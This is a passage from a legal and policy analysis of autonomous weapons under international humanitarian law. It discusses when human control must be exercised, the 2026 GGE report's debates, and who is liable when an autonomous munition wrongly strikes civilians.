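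A more practical solution would be a box on the launch screen where the commander enters how much civilian harm the target would justify. This might work reasonably well, but a commander who fills in the box is assessing the particular operation, so humans would no longer be involved only in design but also in planning.

Human involvement in development is therefore not enough where civilians may be present. It is more likely to be enough where there is no civilian harm to weigh, such as in a stretch of sea with no civilian ships. Even then, someone has to check that no civilian ships are there, and the developer cannot do that during development.

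What the human knows matters as much as when they are involved. The draft of 1 September 2026 would have allowed substantial changes to a weapon's mission parameters if a human carried out or authorised them. Belgium noticed that this could be any human. For example, an employee of the manufacturer might approve a munition's move to the next valley. Belgium wanted the draft to say "a human operating the system".

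The employee would be acting during the attack, so the timing of human involvement would not be the problem. But someone in a factory office may know no more about the people in the next valley than the engineer who wrote the software, and has no place in the chain of command. Their approval would therefore have much the same weakness as decisions programmed during development.

### When the facts change after launch

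A commander's assessment can also go out of date. On 1 September Norway relied on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. Norway reads this as requiring reassessment as circumstances change, so it could not accept wording that suggested a determination before activation was always enough.

Supporters of planning can point out that nobody can recall an artillery shell once it is fired either, and that IHL does not forbid artillery for that reason. The main difference between a shell and an autonomous weapon is flight time. Suppose that events that would have changed the commander's decision happen at random in a district, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one happens between launch and strike is then 1 − e^(−*t*/10), where *t* is the delay in hours.

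| Delay between launch and strike | Chance that the decision is out of date |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.3% |
| 30 minutes | 5% |
| 2 hours | 18% |
| 6 hours | 45% |

The figures are invented, and in a real war such events would not be evenly spread, but the example helps explain why a government can accept planning for one weapon and not for another. The commander's decision is almost certainly still sound after two minutes, but after six hours there is a nearly even chance that it is out of date. The calculation cannot determine how much of this risk is acceptable.

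In the debate of 1 September, the United States acknowledged the concern of Ireland and others that a long time might pass between the human judgement and the weapon's effects, but it also saw practical problems in addressing this. It proposed adding measures, "to the extent feasible", for calling off, pausing or redirecting an attack, or for monitoring the weapon and stepping in. It said this built on the group's 2019 report. The 2018 report had contained nearly the same idea with the same qualification.

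What this measure requires depends mostly on when armies must judge whether intervention is "feasible". Once a munition without a radio is in the air, nobody can intervene. If armies have to consider feasibility only after launch, a ministry can avoid the measure by buying munitions without radios. If they have to consider it when they buy a weapon or choose one for an attack, they must be able to explain why a munition with a radio would not have been suitable. The ICRC reads the duty to take precautions as meaning that an attacker may have to choose a weapon that allows intervention, which supports the stricter approach, while the American wording is compatible with both.

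Ireland's own proposal would have required people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgements throughout the operation of the system. Finland thought this might mean that an operator had to be able to intervene at any moment, which no weapon allows, and suggested deleting the reference to the whole operation. Without it, the proposal would still have required people to have some means of applying their judgements, but it would no longer have been clear for how long.

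### One munition from laboratory to strike

The three claims are easier to compare in a single case. Suppose an army has a munition that finds military trucks by camera. It can fly for two hours, but hills block its radio link after the first. The commander plans the mission at six in the morning and the crew launches at seven. The table lists what people can establish at each point.

| Moment | Distinction | Proportionality | Precautions |
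|---|---|---|---|
| In the laboratory, two years earlier | How often the software confuses civilian and army trucks | How far the warhead's effects reach | Whether to build in a radio and an abort function |
| Planning, 6 a.m. | Whether trucks of this type in the valley are serving the enemy | What destroying one is worth today, and how many civilians are likely to be near | Which weapon, area and hours to choose, and whether to warn people |
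| Flight with the link, 7 to 8 a.m. | Whether the truck on the screen still appears to be a target | Whether the people near it would make the harm excessive | Whether to cancel the strike |
| Flight without the link, 8 to 9 a.m. | Nothing that anyone can still pass to the munition | Nothing that anyone can still pass to the munition | Only the checks that people programmed or set beforehand |

During development, engineers and lawyers can answer the questions of a legal review, but they cannot establish that a particular truck will be a lawful target when the weapon is used. The army that owned the truck may have sold it to a timber company by then.

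At six o'clock, the commander could learn from intelligence reports that the trucks in the valley carry ammunition to the front and that the timber company works elsewhere. The commander can assess the trucks as a group, in that place that morning, but does not know which one the munition will hit or who will be standing beside it.

Between seven and eight, an operator can look at the particular truck. This is the only time anyone can apply all three rules to the actual target, and only if the picture is clear and there is enough time. After eight, only its software and the commander's limits control the munition.

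Whether control during the flight would help depends on who learns about a change. Three things could go wrong at ten past eight:

- Some villagers walk up to the truck. The camera can see them, so a programmed rule might stop the attack without anybody's help.
- The enemy unit surrenders by radio to headquarters. Attacking its soldiers is now unlawful, and the commander knows this, but cannot tell the munition.
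- A family is hiding under the truck's canvas cover. Neither the munition nor the commander knows, so a radio link would make no difference.

The surrender is the clearest case for human control during the attack, because neither better software nor more careful planning would have revealed it. The example of the villagers supports good design, though an operator would be a useful second check if the software missed them. Only better intelligence or a decision not to attack would have saved the family.

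Planning can also reduce the danger from the surrender. The commander could have set the munition to destroy itself at eight, when it would lose its link, though this would have halved the search time. A commander without any link could limit the flight to a few minutes. Design and planning therefore seem to be enough for a short search in a small area with few civilians, but not for a search of several hours in a place where people live, unless the commander can rule out in advance nearly everything that might change.

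### What the 2026 report settles

The September 2026 report does not support the view that human involvement in design is enough. According to Human Rights Watch, it affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. The Chair said when presenting the report the following week that it also specifies how people exercise that control and judgement, according to the United Nations transcript. A state that relied only on its programmers would have to explain who had exercised judgement about the attack.

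The Chair's statement of 4 September on the characterisation of LAWS, recorded in the United Nations transcript, also makes it harder to treat an engineer's choices as a commander's. A weapon limited to a specific group of targets is excluded from the category only if the personnel behind the attack chose that group. An engineer who loads a class of targets at the factory therefore does not take the weapon out of the category. But the statement concerns only which weapons the text covers and does not impose a duty to control them.

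Delegates also broadly agreed that people need not have constant direct control, a point that Türkiye put on the record before adoption. This agreement does not reject all control during the attack. For example, a crew that leaves a munition alone for an hour but can still call it back does not control it constantly or directly, but has all the control that Sri Lanka's more flexible allies asked for.

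The main open question is when planning is enough. Neither the Chair's presentation nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions a general duty to keep the ability to intervene, although a measure on deactivation apparently remained. Without such a duty, Norway can still argue that Article 57 sometimes requires reassessment after launch, and Israel can still argue that measures taken before use can be enough.

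The final text also contains less about developers than the earlier drafts did. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would have required states to take the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account in "the design, development, and use of LAWS". It would also have required them to ensure human judgement and control "across the lifecycle", which could mean at every stage or only over the life cycle as a whole. The adopted report omits the references to design and development, which governments could have quoted to seek credit for careful design or to argue for imposing duties on designers.

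Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the talks will continue until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations on a treaty, so negotiators will have time to return to the subject. If the next draft again requires intervention only where "feasible", it would help to specify whether an army must consider feasibility when it buys the munition or only once the munition is in the air.

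## Who answers when an autonomous weapon breaks the law

If a munition without a working radio link hits a bus, nobody is controlling it at that moment, and the officer who launched it may not know about the bus. Under the GGE's texts, people are still responsible for the strike, but the texts are much less clear about which people and on what grounds.

### What the drafts say about responsibility

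Under a 2019 principle, accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS adds that responsibility cannot be transferred to them either. Another part of the text explains that this is because international humanitarian law binds people and states, not machines. Digital Watch reported that an earlier Chair's summary had already offered this reason as a possible basis for consensus.

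In practice, the statement means that a commander cannot answer an accusation by pointing out that the software chose the target. A munition has no legal duties, so it cannot break the law, and no court can try it or make it pay compensation. But the statement does not identify the responsible person, and it leaves open the possibility that nobody is to blame for a strike.

The fifth part of the December text, known as Box V, contains these provisions:

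- States, parties to armed conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable at all times for their decisions about LAWS, and states should consider this across the whole life cycle.
- States must ensure individual accountability, partly by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.
- States should provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training.
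- States must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by persons, or on territory, under their jurisdiction.
- States must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and to act on them.

A chain of command connects each launch to officers who give the orders, receive the reports and can discipline their subordinates. Human Rights Watch values this chain because it ensures that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful. Stop Killer Robots thought it should be unnecessary to specify a "human" chain of command, since such chains "will and must always be human".

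Delegates argued over most of these provisions in the final week. According to the United Nations transcript, on 2 September 2026 the United States wanted the text to call people "responsible" for their decisions and to keep the word "accountability" for what cannot be transferred to machines. It explained the next day that some delegations treat the words as synonyms, while others use "accountable" only for making people answer for a violation. The two differ, because an officer can have a legal duty, break it and never face an inquiry. Russia wanted both words in both halves of the sentence, and the Chair postponed the matter.

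Another change may matter more. The December text covered decisions "with regard to LAWS", but the sentence the Chair read out on 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, covered decisions "with regard to the use of" LAWS. An engineer who chooses the images used to train a weapon makes a decision about the weapon but arguably not about its use. The United States had also asked to delete the reference to the life cycle, which Pakistan particularly wanted to keep.

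Türkiye questioned the duty to ensure individual accountability. It accepted that individuals can be criminally liable for international crimes, but called it "not fully settled" how this applies when a system selects and engages a target by itself. It therefore preferred "should ensure", or at least "must uphold". The Chair replied that the draft contained terms such as traceability and predictability because of this difficulty. Human Rights Watch reports that those terms were dropped from the adopted text, so the Chair's reply does not apply to it.

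The provision on suppressing violations raised the question of whose violations a state must suppress. The United States said it had no duty to suppress those of other states, and Türkiye wanted the duty limited to a state's own territory. The Geneva Conventions already go further for grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of protected persons. They require every party to search for suspects, whatever their nationality, and to try them or hand them over.

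The Chair listed "measures related to responsibility and accountability" among the adopted report's contents when he presented it the following week, according to the United Nations transcript. Under Türkiye's reading of "must", recorded in the transcript of 4 September, these measures add nothing to each state's existing obligations. The report therefore leaves the general law to determine who is liable.

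### Who can be liable, and for what

International and national law offer several routes, each with its own test.

| Who | What somebody has to prove | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Its forces or officials carried out the act, and the act breached one of its international obligations | Compensation, an apology, a promise not to repeat it |
| The person who ordered or launched the attack | They committed a war crime with intent and knowledge, or in some courts recklessly | Prison |
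| A superior | Subordinates committed crimes, and the superior knew or should have known but failed to prevent or punish them | Prison |
| A developer or maker | They knowingly helped with somebody else's crime, or, in a civil claim, their negligence or defective product caused the harm | Prison for the crime, damages in the civil claim |

A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I and customary law. This includes acts that exceed or contradict orders, a principle that Türkiye told the GGE was not in dispute. Nobody has to prove that the government wanted the harm, but they must show that its forces launched the munition and that the launch broke a rule. Many rules on attacks depend on what the attacker could reasonably have known.

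Criminal liability depends on the person's state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), people intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have taken such awareness to require near certainty. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard in the 2003 Galić case, about the siege of Sarajevo, when it held that reckless attacks on civilians could count as wilful. Carelessness is not enough under either standard, though national military law may punish it.

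Command responsibility is of limited use for autonomous weapons. It holds officers liable for letting their soldiers commit crimes, and a weapon cannot commit a crime. If no human subordinate committed one, the superior had no crime to prevent or punish. An officer who personally orders a launch is liable, if at all, as the attacker.

Developers are even harder to hold criminally liable. The ICC requires a helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, while other tribunals have accepted that it is enough for the helper to know the help would contribute to it. A programmer who finishes work before the war begins will seldom meet either test. According to the United Nations transcript, IHLYI, a non-governmental delegation, reminded the GGE on 2 September that "private sector" is a label for individuals who design, program and test weapons, and who may be personally liable if their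 conduct meets the legal standard. IHLYI also wanted states to make it easier for victims to sue in civil courts.

### One strike in three versions

Suppose a loitering munition that targets army trucks destroys a bus on a country road, killing six passengers, because its software classified the bus as a truck. The following versions of this case have the same outcome but differ in what the people behind the strike knew.

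Suppose a commander reads a test report warning that an autonomous weapon's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for an army truck. The commander has another munition in store that tells them apart more reliably, but still launches this one over a road where it would encounter about 100 civilian vehicles. The state is very probably responsible, because its officer failed to take a feasible precaution in choosing the weapon.

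The commander's criminal liability is less certain. In the worked example of the 100-square-kilometre search, the chance of at least one mistake was 63 per cent if errors are independent. A court that accepts recklessness as grounds for guilt could convict a commander who knew this and went ahead without a good reason. The ICC probably could not, since 63 per cent is well short of the near certainty it would require here. Over five such missions the chance rises above 99 per cent, so the commander can be practically sure that the weapon will hit a civilian vehicle, without knowing which one or when. It is unclear whether this amounts to intending an attack on civilians. If the launch was a crime, a superior who knew that the commander disregarded test reports but did nothing may also be liable.

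If a manufacturer's tester deletes the trials in which a munition attacked buses, and a commander relies on the resulting report with no reason to doubt it, the commander commits no crime. This also makes it hard to convict the tester of complicity in a war crime, because the commander committed none. Prosecutors could argue that the tester used an innocent commander as an instrument, but they would have to prove that the tester wanted civilians to die or was practically certain that they would. Charges of fraud or manslaughter under national law are more realistic.

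The manufacturer may have to pay damages, depending on the country. In the United States, the Supreme Court's *Boyle* decision of 1988 protects military contractors that followed precise government specifications and warned of the dangers they knew about, so a company that concealed a fault would lose this protection. Foreign victims face a further obstacle when their claims arise from combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives sued the American government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 for this reason.

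The state's position depends partly on who employed the tester. If the tester worked for the defence ministry, the state can hardly claim ignorance. If a private company ran the trials, the main question is whether the ministry checked the results properly during its legal review.

**Nobody could have foreseen the error.** The tests were honest and representative, the search area was small, and a drone had just inspected the road. But the bus had a new reflective film on its windows, which made the software classify it as a truck. No one intended the deaths, took an unreasonable risk or was careless, so nobody can be convicted. The state's forces launched the munition, but it is doubtful that they broke a rule. Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the principle of distinction when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake. If it does not, the families have no claim against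 anyone under IHL.

Human error can lead to a similar result. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military found that some of its personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but did not consider the violations war crimes because the personnel had not known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people faced administrative or disciplinary measures, and none faced criminal charges. Assigning responsibility is harder in the case of the bus with the reflective film because there is no careless crew to discipline.

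### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the general problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's operator responsible because the operator can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns while in use may follow rules that nobody wrote and that its makers could not have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover some of the harm they cause.

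Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had disclosed that the system might make choices they could not predict, or to blame the commander if the orders did not determine what the machine did. Punishing the machine would make no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so using such weapons would be wrong.

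Sparrow's aircraft acts for reasons, unlike a munition that mistakes a bus for a truck. The munition's error is more like a defect than a decision, and people have long held each other responsible for defects. The argument from unpredictability applies better to present weapons, but it covers only errors like the one with the reflective film. In the other two versions of the strike, someone is clearly to blame, even if the prosecution might fail.

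An army's use of a weapon is attributable to its state, however autonomous the weapon is. But the families still need to show a breach of the law and find somewhere to bring the claim. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held in Germany v. Italy that a state keeps its immunity in foreign courts even when its forces are accused of serious violations in war. Governments often prefer to pay without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians who had died on the airliner.

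A state's liability also doesn't satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person to bear moral responsibility. The reply is that people are responsible for choosing to use the weapon. The officer who launches a munition and the minister who buys it know it will make mistakes, even though they cannot know which ones. The lawyer Marta Bo examined the legal side in a 2021 article on the war crime of attacking civilians, where criminal liability depends largely on whether the crime includes knowingly taking a risk.

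This reply is persuasive as far as it goes, but it changes what the person is guilty of. The commander is to blame for launching recklessly, so one who launched after a careful and reasonable assessment bears no blame for the deaths on the bus. That seems the right result for a criminal court, but six families have lost someone and nobody owes them anything. Compensation without fault would deal with this better than a search for a culprit. The 1972 convention on liability for space objects sets a precedent by making the launching state pay for damage on the ground whether or not it was careless. Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) for making states pay for serious violations involving autonomous weapons, though a scheme limited to violations might still miss an accident like this one.

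Legal writing from 2026 focuses more on proof and standards of fault than on whether anyone could be responsible in principle. If the presumption of illegality Shereshevsky discusses for decision aids also covered autonomous weapons, families would not have to prove what happened inside the software. This could be especially hard to prove in the shifting networks Sari describes, where the error might lie in any of several machines. In the GGE, Mozambique insisted that more autonomy "should not create a gap in responsibility".

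### The operator who takes the blame

Institutions under pressure to name a responsible person may name the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

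A civilian case shows how this can work. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and poor oversight of its drivers.

A military operator who never touches a phone could still be in a worse position. An operator who has 10 seconds to make a 20-second check cannot finish it, however attentive they are. After the strike on the bus, the log will record that the system displayed the target and the operator did not press the button. An army could present this as the individual accountability that the December text requires states to ensure, without holding responsible the officer who set the pace or the ministry that bought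 the system. Automation bias makes the same outcome likely even when the operator has enough time.

Blaming the operator is fair only if the operator had the information to recognise the mistake, the time to judge it and the means to prevent it. Otherwise an inquiry should look at whoever withheld these things. If only people who could have intervened can be blamed, an army has an incentive to buy munitions that nobody can stop, because doing so protects its staff. The decision to buy or launch such a munition therefore has to be open to the same scrutiny as a failure to intervene.

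### Investigations and the next strike

Telling the three versions of the bus strike apart requires an investigation, but the paragraph on investigations was among the most contested in this part of the text. On 2 September Russia called it interference in internal affairs and wanted to delete it. The United States said the paragraph presented good practice as a legal obligation. Pakistan answered that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and that the word "internal" in the paragraph left each state free to choose how. Ukraine also considered the duty to investigate part of customary law.

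Pakistan and the United States were partly talking about different things. The ICRC's study of customary law finds a duty to investigate war crimes. The draft was wider, covering any incident that may involve a violation of IHL, even if nobody suspects a crime. The wider version suits autonomous weapons better, because nobody can tell a hidden fault from an unforeseeable one without examining the tests and logs.

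On the morning of 3 September, the Chair explained that he had cut the paragraph down to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations transcript. The shortened version left out the words about investigation, reporting and appropriate action. That afternoon, the United Kingdom said the sentence now seemed to lack an object and suggested mechanisms "for addressing" incidents. The United States proposed replacing "must" with "need to", Panama wanted to keep "must", and Russia preferred to say that states "are encouraged to" have such mechanisms. The Chair could not resolve the disagreement during the meeting.

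An investigation also needs evidence. Pakistan said it did not see how states could ensure accountability without traceability. The United Kingdom cautioned that "traceability" does not generally refer to finding an accountable decision-maker. That is a fair point, and an inquiry needs more than the operational logs that the Utrecht speaker wanted states to keep. The munition's log can show why the software chose the bus, but only orders, test reports and training files can show who knew that it might. Some of this material may belong to the manufacturer, so a ministry that wants its own investigators to have access would be wise to write that into the contract.

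Stop Killer Robots argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly stresses the human role in the use of force as a way to ensure responsibility and accountability. Control also depends on responsibility, because what investigators learn from one strike gives the next commander more control. Once they have traced the error to the reflective film and warned every unit, a commander can keep the munition away from roads where such buses run. A commander who ignores the warning is in the same position as the one who ignored the test report. But if the army keeps no logs, or never passes on what it finds, its officers can truthfully say after each strike that they could not have foreseen the error.
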